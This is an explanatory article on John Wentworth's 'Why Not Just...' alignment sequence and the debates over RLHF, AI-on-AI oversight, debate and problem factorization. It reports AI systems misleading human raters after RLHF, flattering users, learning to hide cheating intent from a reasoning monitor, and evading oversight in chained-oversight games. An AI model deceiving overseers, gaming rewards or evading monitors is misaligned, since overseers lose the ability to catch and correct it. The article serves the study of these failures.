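# John Wentworth's "Why Not Just..." sequence and the disputes over it

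## What is the sequence, and by what test does it judge alignment plans?

"Why Not Just..." is a sequence of short posts about AI safety that John Wentworth published between June 2022 and March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. In most of them he argues that a popular plan for making advanced AI safe would fail. The plans include training AI on human approval, having one AI watch another, splitting the work into small pieces, and handing the safety research itself to AI. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, is an alignment researcher whose work is mostly theoretical. He previously worked at several small startups, and he draws many of his arguments from how companies behave.

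All of these plans aim at alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones rated good. Oversight is a broader term for people checking an AI's outputs, plans or internal activity for problems, often with AI help. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges which is right. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to try to work out what the network is computing.

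### The posts and their status

The series of rants began in June 2022 with *Godzilla Strategies*, in which Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee, debate or help design another with asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Early in August he attacked problem factorization, which means splitting a hard problem into small tasks that people or AIs can solve separately and recombine. He followed it with a short piece arguing that a system can be opaque, or dangerous, even when people understand every part of it. Unlike the other posts, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* sketches a plan of his own, which is to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and point it at a better goal.

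On 12 August came *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), aimed at the hope of catching a dangerous AI by monitoring what it thinks about. *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*, on training AIs to imitate people, was next, and *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* appeared at the end of the month. After a gap of half a year Wentworth added two more in March 2023. One concerned AI tools for alignment researchers. The other, dated 9 March, was *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*

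In his post on problem factorization, Wentworth called the series "uncharitable rants about alignment proposals". He said that the rants convey his underlying intuitions and that his considered opinions are usually kinder. One reader objected that a deliberately one-sided rant leaves other people to fix the errors and write the balanced version, and that working out a considered view first would be more cooperative. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought the benefits were larger, because readers could argue directly with the intuitions that produce his beliefs, and because a rant took so much less time that he would actually write it.

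Wentworth attached no such warning to the post on iterative design, and he defended its main conclusion in the comments, saying he was nearly certain of it.

### The argument from trial and error

That post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, sets out the test that Wentworth applies to alignment plans. It grew partly out of an argument with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who had said that Wentworth could not fairly explain why other people value learning by small experiments. Wentworth complained in return that people praised iteration without asking how it fails.

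Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. Wentworth calls this the iterative design loop and agrees that it usually works. If it works for alignment too, people will notice the faults in AI systems and repair them, or at least avoid making them worse, and humanity probably survives. Most futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore ones in which the loop has failed. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should focus on those futures, because the others probably turn out all right anyway.

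His readers already knew of two reasons for failure. In a fast takeoff, AI capabilities jump suddenly, and the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try. In deceptive misalignment, an AI with the wrong goals behaves well to mislead its overseers, so watching its behaviour reveals nothing. Wentworth thought both were dangerous, but he did not count either among the most robust ways for the loop to fail, and he spent most of the post on duller ones.

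Wentworth starts with a software executive who is worried about bugs. The executive pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the management dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers soon stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard improves, but the customers' experience stays the same and then gets worse as undetected faults pile up. Some bugs may really disappear early on, but the executive can no longer see the rest and so can't iterate on fixing them.

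Wentworth thought RLHF had the same structure. A person rates what the AI did, and training pushes the AI towards high ratings. This makes the errors that raters notice rarer, but it doesn't penalise errors they systematically overlook, and it favours those that make an answer look better. Selection for high ratings is enough to produce this effect, even if the model isn't very capable and has no wish to deceive, so Wentworth expected it even in weak systems. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment strategy he knew of that actively damaged the loop, while other plans might merely fail to help. He also thought the mistake extended beyond RLHF. One of the failures he considered most likely was that a developer would see warning signs, train until they stopped appearing, and never deal with the cause.

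Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems and humanity is still here. He answers that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. A commenter instead argues that competition usually stops the damage long before it spreads, because companies that hide too many problems lose customers and go under, governments that do so lose elections, and the people inside them move on to healthier organisations. Courts step in when competition fails. Another commenter doubts that a single AI with one set of goals would have similar safeguards.

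[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Another commenter doubted that a single AI with one set of goals would come with any such safeguard."]

Feedback loops can also fail for reasons other than hidden faults. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works as advertised, and he shares it online. He never asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, though the model would have told him that they could. Testing how well the generator produced power would not have revealed that danger.

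Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord to show why having an AI suggest the questions may not help. The lord watches an enemy's technologist make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the mixing is a ceremony that lets people see from afar. He lacks the background to tell which is right, and hearing the AIs debate doesn't give it to him. He could run the experiment, but that would mean mixing explosives at home on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. He would have much the same difficulty choosing a human expert to advise him.

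Leaded gasoline is an example of a harm that appears slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people could be seen only after decades of large-scale use. A commenter objected that its inventors knew it was harmful and sold it for profit, so it is a poorer example of an invisible problem than the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer.

Wentworth takes the last failure from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom he quotes at length. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and count what works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't measure success this way, because persuading Bob and informing him can look the same from outside. Reported crime can likewise differ from actual crime. In most engineering, Wentworth says, people know roughly what they want, but in alignment, working that out is a central part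 of the problem.

### What happened with human feedback

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the prediction about RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming tasks and questions about long passages were correct, then compared the verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, the models convinced the judges more often without getting more of the tasks right. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming tasks. Nobody had trained the models to mislead. The result is close to what Wentworth described, but the models were small and the judges hurried, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems.

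A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. By the company's account, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained. Good test results had misled OpenAI, as the dashboard misled the executive in Wentworth's story. The loop then worked because plenty of people can recognise flattery.

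The word "uniquely" has held up less well. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that an automated monitor could catch a model cheating on coding tasks by reading its written reasoning. When they used the monitor to penalise reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down. This fits Wentworth's broader warning better than his singling out of human feedback, because training against any detector can make it less reliable.

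### Does iteration simply work or fail?

One commenter called Wentworth's argument structurally invalid. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that sorting futures into those where iteration works and those where it fails rules out from the start that the fixes might move us from one group to the other. The commenter preferred a continuous scale with a threshold for survival. In this view, research on RLHF moves us up the scale, but it may or may not be able to reach the threshold.

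Wentworth replied that companies already iterate as part of ordinary business. Customers complain, engineers log bugs, and companies train away the faults they see, whether or not alignment researchers get involved. Suppose that commercial effort can handle problems up to difficulty *c*, and that extra research on RLHF raises the limit to *c* + *r*. The research saves us only if the true difficulty falls between the two. Wentworth thought that range was small enough to neglect, but the commenter thought it covered quite a few plausible futures, including some where RLHF fails but early failures lead researchers to something better.

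When a commenter questioned him, Wentworth went further and put the probability that relying on iteration fails for human-level or stronger AI close to 1. The commenter pointed out that this differs from the claim that alignment will prove either easy or very hard, with little in between. Wentworth agreed, and explained that he had led with the argument that needed the fewest assumptions. The commenter also noted that Christiano, whose scenario Wentworth relied on, considered the effect far less important than Wentworth did. The claim about business also has a weakness, because Christiano and other researchers concerned with safety helped develop RLHF, though companies might have developed it without them.

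Other readers asked whether anyone can make progress on the futures Wentworth cares about. They argued that technical fields mostly advance by iteration, so work that can't use it has poor odds, and a less important but more tractable problem may be the better choice. They added that researchers can restate a hard problem so that it allows trial and error. One reader's example was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it internally represents as true. Researchers had set it up so that people could propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. Wentworth accepted much of this. He said that making hidden things visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches and the reason interpretability is valuable. Another reader wondered whether Wentworth's preferred approach, working out a precise account of what we want, was also a process of guessing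 and correcting, in which case the same objections would apply to it.

### The case for uncertainty

Max Harms, a researcher and novelist, took up the dispute in October 2025 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* Wentworth had cited his own older post against Harms's proposal to build AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or shut it down and helping them do so. Harms agreed that iterating towards a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but he and Wentworth disagreed over whether anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

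Harms imagines a system called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand fast and very clever people working together. Training has made it roughly corrigible in familiar situations. It reasons in readable language, interpretability researchers study its internals, and the people in charge are cautious to the point of paranoia. Harms then goes through Wentworth's failure modes and judges each one serious but not certain to be fatal. For example, watchers might notice a jump in ability, and a partly corrigible AI might look for faults in itself and report them. Philosophers could examine its arguments after someone had paraphrased them to remove persuasive wording.

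Harms groups the dangers into three and guesses a 25 percent chance of disaster from sudden jumps in capability, 50 percent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. The chance of escaping all three is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms offers this as thinking aloud. The multiplication treats the dangers as independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30 percent with the same guesses.

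In reply, Wentworth questioned the step where the AI searches itself for faults. Training can reward Yunna for producing text that sounds like the result of such a search, but it doesn't directly reward doing the search, and faking one may well be easier. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding, but has evidence of it if the student keeps solving harder problems with the teacher out of the room. Values are harder to test than skills, and an AI may know that people are watching, but Harms held that careful tests still provide some evidence.

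Wentworth thought that measuring an easy thing as a stand-in for a hard one mostly fails in practice, because people tend to be wrong about how the two are connected. In his view, they may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction, and would often do better to ignore the measurement. That is too strong as a general rule. Because Wen's team could check against known answers, they found that approval and correctness had diverged, and researchers who have such answers can improve their measurements. The problem remains where the answers aren't known, as with an AI's reasons for behaving well.

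Harms had also asked whether other fields make progress despite problems like these. Wentworth said they mostly don't. In his view, the fields that advance have found a way around the problem, such as a market in which a fair share of customers can recognise a bad product, and the rest stagnate or fake their progress.

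## Can one AI be trusted to keep another in check?

If people can't find the flaws in an AI's work, an obvious remedy is to have another AI look for them. Developers could set one system to watch another, let two argue in front of a human judge, or use a fairly trustworthy one to help build its successor. *Godzilla Strategies* rejects all three. Wentworth took the image of using one monster to stop another from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who used it to mock the idea of having software correct the errors of failing hardware. Mickens wrote that this "does not lead to rising property values in Tokyo", a line Wentworth repeats in capitals throughout the post.

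### What the mayor should conclude

Researchers who work on these schemes discuss how the schemes might fail. One AI may become much stronger than the other, the two may collude, or the balance they settle into may be bad for people. Wentworth grants that listing such failures helps guide technical work, but he worries that people who have seen a fix for every known problem will start to think the plan might succeed.

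Wentworth asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo. Advisers have presented a long plan for the monster fight, with a safeguard against every danger the mayor can think of. Wentworth says the mayor should still expect the city to be destroyed, even if the mayor can't name the flaw in the plan. His reason is that something nobody thought of will go wrong, and the plan leaves no room to recover.

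Most of the argument depends on that last point, which Wentworth makes separately for each scheme. Developers have one AI oversee another because they can't spot the relevant problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody else will notice it. In a debate, people rely on the AIs to expose errors in a plan and have no other way of finding them. When one AI helps to build another, developers can't count on detecting misalignment in the new AI, because they would already have used any better test on the AI that helped build it.

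The third case is the weakest. As the commenter localdeity pointed out, a parent might have good aims and modest abilities while its child is more capable and has bad aims, so a test could pass the parent and fail the child. Localdeity also thought "goes wrong" covered too much. If an AI starts to act dangerously and someone manages to switch it off, people can still find out what happened and try again.

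### Debate as a very long trial

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to show the judge exactly where the other's argument fails, and the judge doesn't have to follow the rest.

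A mathematical analogy motivates the hope. A judge who works alone and has time only for quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also tried a toy version in which the judge was a simple image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

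In his post on problem factorization, Wentworth renamed debate the "Extremely Long Jury Trial", in which the lawyers are superintelligent and their arguments are too long for any human to check. Each lawyer reads the other's case and points out its holes to the jury. Wentworth is sarcastic about how reliably juries reach the truth, and ends his argument there. He labelled this post, among others, uncharitable. He doesn't address the important possibility that juries, even if they are poor at finding the truth, may do better after hearing two lawyers than they would alone.

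Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models that could read it argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

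But these judges lacked only a text, and the debaters could quote it to them. Wentworth's medieval lord, who hears two AIs disagree about gunpowder, lacks the background to understand the answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested both kinds of gap. Judges again did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges had not seen. When the judges had the same information and were only less capable, as in mathematics and logic questions, the results were mixed. So debate can help to convey facts the judge hasn't seen, but the evidence that it makes up for missing ability is much weaker.

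### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Several readers pointed out that real computers already work the way Mickens mocked. localdeity's employer has sold billions of dollars' worth of products that use software to detect and repair hardware faults. Another commenter listed chips that restart a frozen processor, sets of three computers that vote on an answer, and simple programs that check the output of complicated ones. If a system fails only when its main component fails and the checker also misses the fault, the chance of failure is the product of the two probabilities. Engineers can make the checker simple and limit its powers so that its own mistakes do no harm.

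For AI, this suggests an overseer that can only trip a switch to shut the other system down. In localdeity's version of the analogy, someone has cut off Godzilla's limbs and tied him in place with his jaws around Mega-Godzilla's neck. If he fails to bite, people are no worse off than without him, unless they took bigger risks because he was there.

Wentworth replied that data storage has a theory behind it and alignment has nothing comparable. Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming worked out how information survives noise, so engineers can prove that a code will repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Wentworth would be far more hopeful about using one AI to oversee another if alignment had a theory that strong, tested in practice.

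localdeity thought partial safeguards could add up even without such a theory. One might search a network for parts that work out how to break into computers, another might watch for odd use of processing power, and a third might flag any large region that the others can't interpret. Each could be poor on its own, but hundreds of them might give decent odds. Wentworth expected them to fail together. If the safeguards are themselves opaque networks trained on how an AI used to think, a change in its thinking could defeat all of them at once, without any intention to deceive. He added that a safeguard helps only if it doesn't create new ways to fail.

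An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Ten safeguards each miss half of all dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, a failure gets past all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If each still misses half, but one failure in ten is of a kind that none of them can detect, the combined miss rate is about 10 percent, and adding ten more safeguards of the same sort would barely change it. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 50 percent miss rate in both cases.

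One commenter who defended Wentworth's conclusion pointed to similar problems in engineering, where hard drives from the same batch tend to fail together and a checksum catches random errors but doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. An AI that evades its checks is closer to tampering, so computer security may be a better comparison than hardware failure. Building more AIs doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* observed that a 10 percent chance of alignment probably means a 10 percent chance that all the AIs turn out well and a 90 percent chance that none does, rather than that one in ten will.

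When pressed on what he opposed, Wentworth said he mostly objected to plans whose main source of safety is one AI saving us from another. He didn't count AI research assistants, because a human remains in the loop. He also allowed that an AI overseer might work if people had excellent interpretability tools, though he thought the tools would then provide nearly all of the safety. This position is much narrower than the post suggests, and it is compatible with localdeity's kill switch. Adding an overseer to a system that developers would run anyway can reduce the risk. The monster analogy applies best when developers would not dare to run the system without an overseer.

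### Competition and chains of overseers

One commenter drew another objection from economics and politics. Customers do better when companies compete than under a monopoly, politicians treat people better when they might lose an election, and small states gain when several great powers want their support. In each case, the weaker party may understand much less than the stronger ones. The commenter also thought the analogy got the number of monsters wrong, because the choice is between two copies of one AI and one copy each of two different AIs. On this view, having rivals doesn't increase the monsters' total power, and people can support whichever rival is more helpful.

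Wentworth answered that humans in a Godzilla film are about as important to the fight as a fly. Their help might give one monster a slight advantage, but probably not enough to make up for the trouble of not stepping on them. He expected the same of AI at about human level, because anyone who can easily copy a mind gains so much in scale and coordination that human preferences soon stop mattering. A commenter replied that developers already choose between rival AIs in a sense, since training keeps the versions that people rate more highly. That gives people bargaining power during training, which they could lose later. Customers and voters can also walk away from a bad choice, and the argument from competition depends on people keeping that ability.

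A different commenter said that serious proposals start with a roughly human Tokyo policeman whom the mayor can understand, rather than with a monster. The policeman helps train a slightly stronger policeman, who does the same in turn, and each one still does what the previous one wants. The chain may reach a very powerful police force that is still on the city's side, or it may stop partway, when an officer reports that the next recruit would be a real Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to prevent it.

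Wentworth imagined a hundred creatures, ranging gradually from a policeman to Godzilla, each trying to control the next, with the mayor giving orders at the bottom. He thought this was the original plan with a hundred more places where it could fail. The commenter suggested many interlocking chains, so that the city could survive a few corrupt officers. This again raises the question of independence, because extra chains help only if they fail in different places.

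In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in computer code, and a war game. For each game, they estimated how skill at deceiving and at overseeing grows with a model's general rating on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess players. They then calculated the success rate of a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player wins about ten of every eleven points, the chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the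 code task and 9.4 percent in the war game. The rates were lower still for stronger final systems.

These figures come from fitted curves and artificial games, and a chain counts as a success only if every link holds, so they are weak evidence about interlocking chains. They still support Wentworth on the simple version, since even in the best of the four games oversight succeeds only about half the time. The spread between the games also shows that how well oversight works depends heavily on the task, which makes a general verdict for or against it hard to defend.

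Supporters of debate have meanwhile proposed less demanding uses for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to justify using a debate-trained AI for alignment research inside the company. The sketch covers a system that is not extremely superhuman, in a setting where a few mistakes are tolerable. Continued training then keeps the error rate down, provided that the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. Restricting the AI to work where single errors are recoverable addresses Wentworth's point about unrecoverable errors, but debate training alone can't guarantee that the model won't deliberately underperform.

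Wentworth also doubted that starting with weak, harmless systems would help enough. Eli, who supports using weaker AIs to align stronger ones, wrote up a conversation in which Wentworth agreed that weak systems can help. Eli thought they might well account for half of the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth replied that this would only double the pace, and that humanity will either solve alignment or miss by a factor of more than ten. Eli largely accepted this, but he thought AI might contribute 90 percent or more, and he was less hopeful than Wentworth about the alternatives.

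### Dangers the AI never thinks about

Wentworth argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* that an overseer that could read every thought in another AI without error might still not be enough to keep that AI in check. His example is the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby. Nobody had plotted against the plant, and probably hardly anyone thought about it. Wentworth guesses that more than 99 percent of the extinctions humans cause happen this way, through pesticides, deforestation, construction or new predators.

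A powerful AI might likewise give off enormous waste heat, or decide that oxygen is a nuisance because it causes rust and fire. An overseer looking for thoughts about killing people would find none. To raise the alarm, it would have to work out for itself that the plan is lethal, and the plan may be very complicated.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought this kind of disaster much less likely than one involving deception. He argued that people don't want an AI to seize power and will try to notice if it does, so if they fail, it is most likely because the AI has been thinking about what they can see. He agreed that a strong enough AI could ignore people altogether, as someone building a house can ignore a colony of ants. Wentworth said this was where they disagreed, because he didn't think the AI would have to be very strong. He imagined himself in a policy dispute with a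 few dozen people of well below average intelligence. They might manage a small protest, but he would find the one or two officials who mattered, persuade them, and never need to think about the protest.

Shlegeris then proposed simply asking the AI every five minutes whether it was unaligned, whether it would end up taking power from people, and "will we be happy with the outcomes?" He argued that a capable AI would know the answers well before it could kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate, and an overseer could look for the deceit.

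Wentworth doubted that anyone would ask the question, and doubted even more that the AI's reply would answer it. GPT-3, then a leading language model, would only have predicted what text tends to follow such a question on the internet. Someone with good interpretability tools could confirm that it wasn't trying to deceive, and a manager could then conclude that the reply was safe to trust, even though it had nothing to do with what the AI really expected. Wentworth thought later training methods would have the same problem, since nobody knew how to train a model to answer questions from its own picture of the world. Shlegeris disagreed. He thought a model that was dangerous but still answered questions well, as judged by human raters, would have to be thinking about deception.

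Another participant, William_S, asked why an AI that can't tell us whether we'll like a fusion generator should be able to design one that works. Ramana Kumar answered that a developer can measure whether a generator produces power, but has no such measure of whether people will be happy with the results. William_S suggested rewarding an AI for criticisms that make people see they would regret a plan. He admitted that the AI might also learn to talk people out of good plans, and they would then need something like debate to sort the criticisms. He thought this was hard but possibly tractable.

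Wentworth's remaining objection was that people don't know which questions to ask. Asking whether we'll be happy with a result misses harms that we would hate if we noticed them but never will. Asking the AI what else to ask doesn't obviously help, because we would need the same missing knowledge to judge its answer.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a misaligned AI would have to reject many of the easiest plans while it runs on computers that people watch and can switch off. Those plans, such as openly asking for more resources, would reveal its misalignment. If it chooses more laborious plans that reveal nothing, something must be steering it away from getting caught, and Shah would call that thinking about how to deceive people. If its habits are so good that the easy plans never occur to it, those habits must have come from somewhere, and overseers had a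 chance to see them form during training.

Shah held that this applies even to very intelligent systems, because it depends on which plans are available, not on how clever the AI is. He was more sympathetic to Wentworth once an AI is loose on the internet, running on machines that nobody oversees. The argument is good for systems inside a developer's data centre, as long as the people there would switch off an AI that gave itself away. It is weaker when a plan looks harmless, because the AI then has nothing to hide and no reason to reject the plan.

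### Pointing the search at a better goal

Wentworth noticed that people who propose elaborate oversight schemes often add that everything would go better with great interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he suggests using the tools without the schemes. His plan assumes two things about what training produces inside a network. The first is that the AI forms an internal concept close to something we'd want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. This would follow from some version of his natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that different minds learning about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. The second is that the AI develops a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach almost any goal it is given.

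If both hold, developers find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. They would probably have to repeat this during training, while the search was still forming, so that a misaligned AI didn't emerge first. They would also have to express the target in the network's internal language, and Wentworth guessed that user intention would be easier to express than human values.

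This method is attractive because developers set the AI's goal directly, so they no longer have to hope that training produced the one they wanted. They still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

A commenter who found the idea a useful baseline doubted that advanced AI would contain a search of this kind, because searching is slow and training rewards shortcuts suited to the task. Another gave the example of a chess engine, whose rules of thumb for judging a position are all about winning. Most of those rules would become useless if the engine were told to collect as many pawns as possible instead. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide wherever the exit is. People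 seem to work like this too. He described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, and who had simply worked out how to do each.

The first commenter also preferred schemes that can benefit even from poor tools. In a debate, even a crude reading of a few neurons might let one AI point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting the search gets no benefit from tools unless they are good enough to find the right parts and change them correctly.

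## Can aligning AI be split into small, separately solved tasks?

Problem factorization aims to keep every task down to a few minutes' work, so that no AI produces work too long or complicated for overseers to check. Wentworth thinks people are bad at dividing problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company has seen this.

### A tree of people with fifteen minutes each

Christiano described the best-known version in 2016 and named it HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Using the machine is therefore like consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best available precise definition of a person's considered judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

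*Factored Cognition*, an introduction by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, gives a more concrete picture. In fifteen minutes at a computer, you can look things up and do some calculations, but you can't learn enough physics to answer a question about supersymmetry. Suppose you could hand out tasks to 100 very fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on, there are a million people at the third level down, and nobody in the tree has worked for more than fifteen minutes.

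Nobody could run such a tree, so developers would approximate it by training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest form, imitative amplification. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the two working together, and they repeat the process with the improved model. Each round adds roughly one layer to the tree.

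The process is appealing because it starts from ordinary human behaviour. Developers can record many people working for ten minutes, but very few working for ten years. The finished system also has to be about as capable as AI trained by other methods, or developers will use those instead. Christiano himself suspected that a version built on imitation would fall short of what its underlying prediction system could do.

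### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth calls HCH the Infinite Bureaucracy. He says most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and their organisations still work badly. This is his answer to an imagined supporter who says HCH's members differ from real bureaucrats because they are all just trying to help. He blames bureaucracies' problems on a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces, meaning places to divide a problem so that the people on each side need to know little about the other. People can reuse interfaces that someone has already found, but new ones are hard to find.

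A commenter with experience of engineering teams wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip goes away when someone realises that the users need something slightly different. If a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, nobody would know enough about both the laser and the algorithm to find such a fix.

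Another commenter objected that companies clearly achieve things no individual could. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. A hundred people also have a hundred times as many working hours. For alignment, he said, the group has to succeed without any member doing a large share of the work, and the plan fails if even one subproblem can't be divided without missing something crucial. This demanding standard applies only if everyone has the same short time limit. Developers could give an indivisible subproblem to one person for a year, but they would then again need training data that hardly exists.

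Wentworth also argued that the tree selects for persuasive messages, whatever their senders intend. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores the assigned question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping, the next person up may pass it on even though it is wrong. With a million people at the bottom, one such reply in ten thousand makes a hundred. When these replies meet on the way up, someone has to choose which to forward, so whatever reaches the top has been chosen repeatedly for its persuasiveness. Honest people make this worse because they tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and one-sided answers are more likely to be passed on.

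When a reader asked whether it would help if people in the tree could run experiments, Wentworth said he'd be a lot more optimistic. He also imagined a tree made of copies of himself, and thought they would mostly refuse to take part. Left to organise themselves, they would form small teams, start a forum and offer bounties for solutions. He expected them to watch out for runaway messages, but he distrusted that thought because most people probably believe that a bureaucracy of themselves would work better than existing ones, and most of them are probably wrong.

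### Ten minutes each

Ought tested a related idea by having people solve math problems in relay. *Solving math problems by relay*, the official write-up by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, confirms a commenter's statement that each player had ten minutes. Wentworth had recalled about five.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of it. Players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn.

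One player remembered opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the whole turn to read it. Turns went better when a previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the rest. On one puzzle the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer, but their answer to another was off by 0.00000001.

Wentworth had heard a bleaker account from a participant, who said that progress rarely accumulated and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. He concluded that people had utterly failed to divide the problems, as he expected from watching companies. The results don't support that strong a conclusion. The relays averaged 72 minutes of work per puzzle, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen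 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so many stopped before they had a fair chance of solving the puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone. The game also differed from HCH, because players worked one after another and could see the whole puzzle. In 2019, Ought moved on to software that divides a task into a tree and shows each person only one part.

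Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful than Wentworth, expected trouble before anyone played. Shlegeris, who came up with the game, had suggested a harder puzzle that he thought would take him about five hours alone. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, which is over 250 person-hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. His intuition was that the relay would never finish unless it happened to reach an expert who could solve the puzzle outright. For a 45-minute puzzle, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the earlier notes and solve it alone.

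Ought's experiment had fewer than 300 turns in total, so it couldn't test Shah's figure. But Shah's prediction weakens Wentworth's guess that people believe in factorization because they've never worked at a real company. Shah expected the difficulty and still thought an AI version could work.

### Would a bureaucracy of copies be different?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to the comparison with real institutions because the members of HCH all want the same thing. Economists' models of why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, assume that people have different interests, and most of the inefficiency disappears without that assumption. HCH also has unlimited free labour in theory, so it can do a lot of tedious coordination. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but wanted to know why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

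Wentworth answered that a major obstacle is assigning credit, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but he thought the missing information mattered at least as much. People can learn from prices what is worth producing, and that would be useful even if everyone had the same goal.

A commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. Wei Dai replied that people with different goals also have a reason to misstate their prices, a problem that HCH would avoid.

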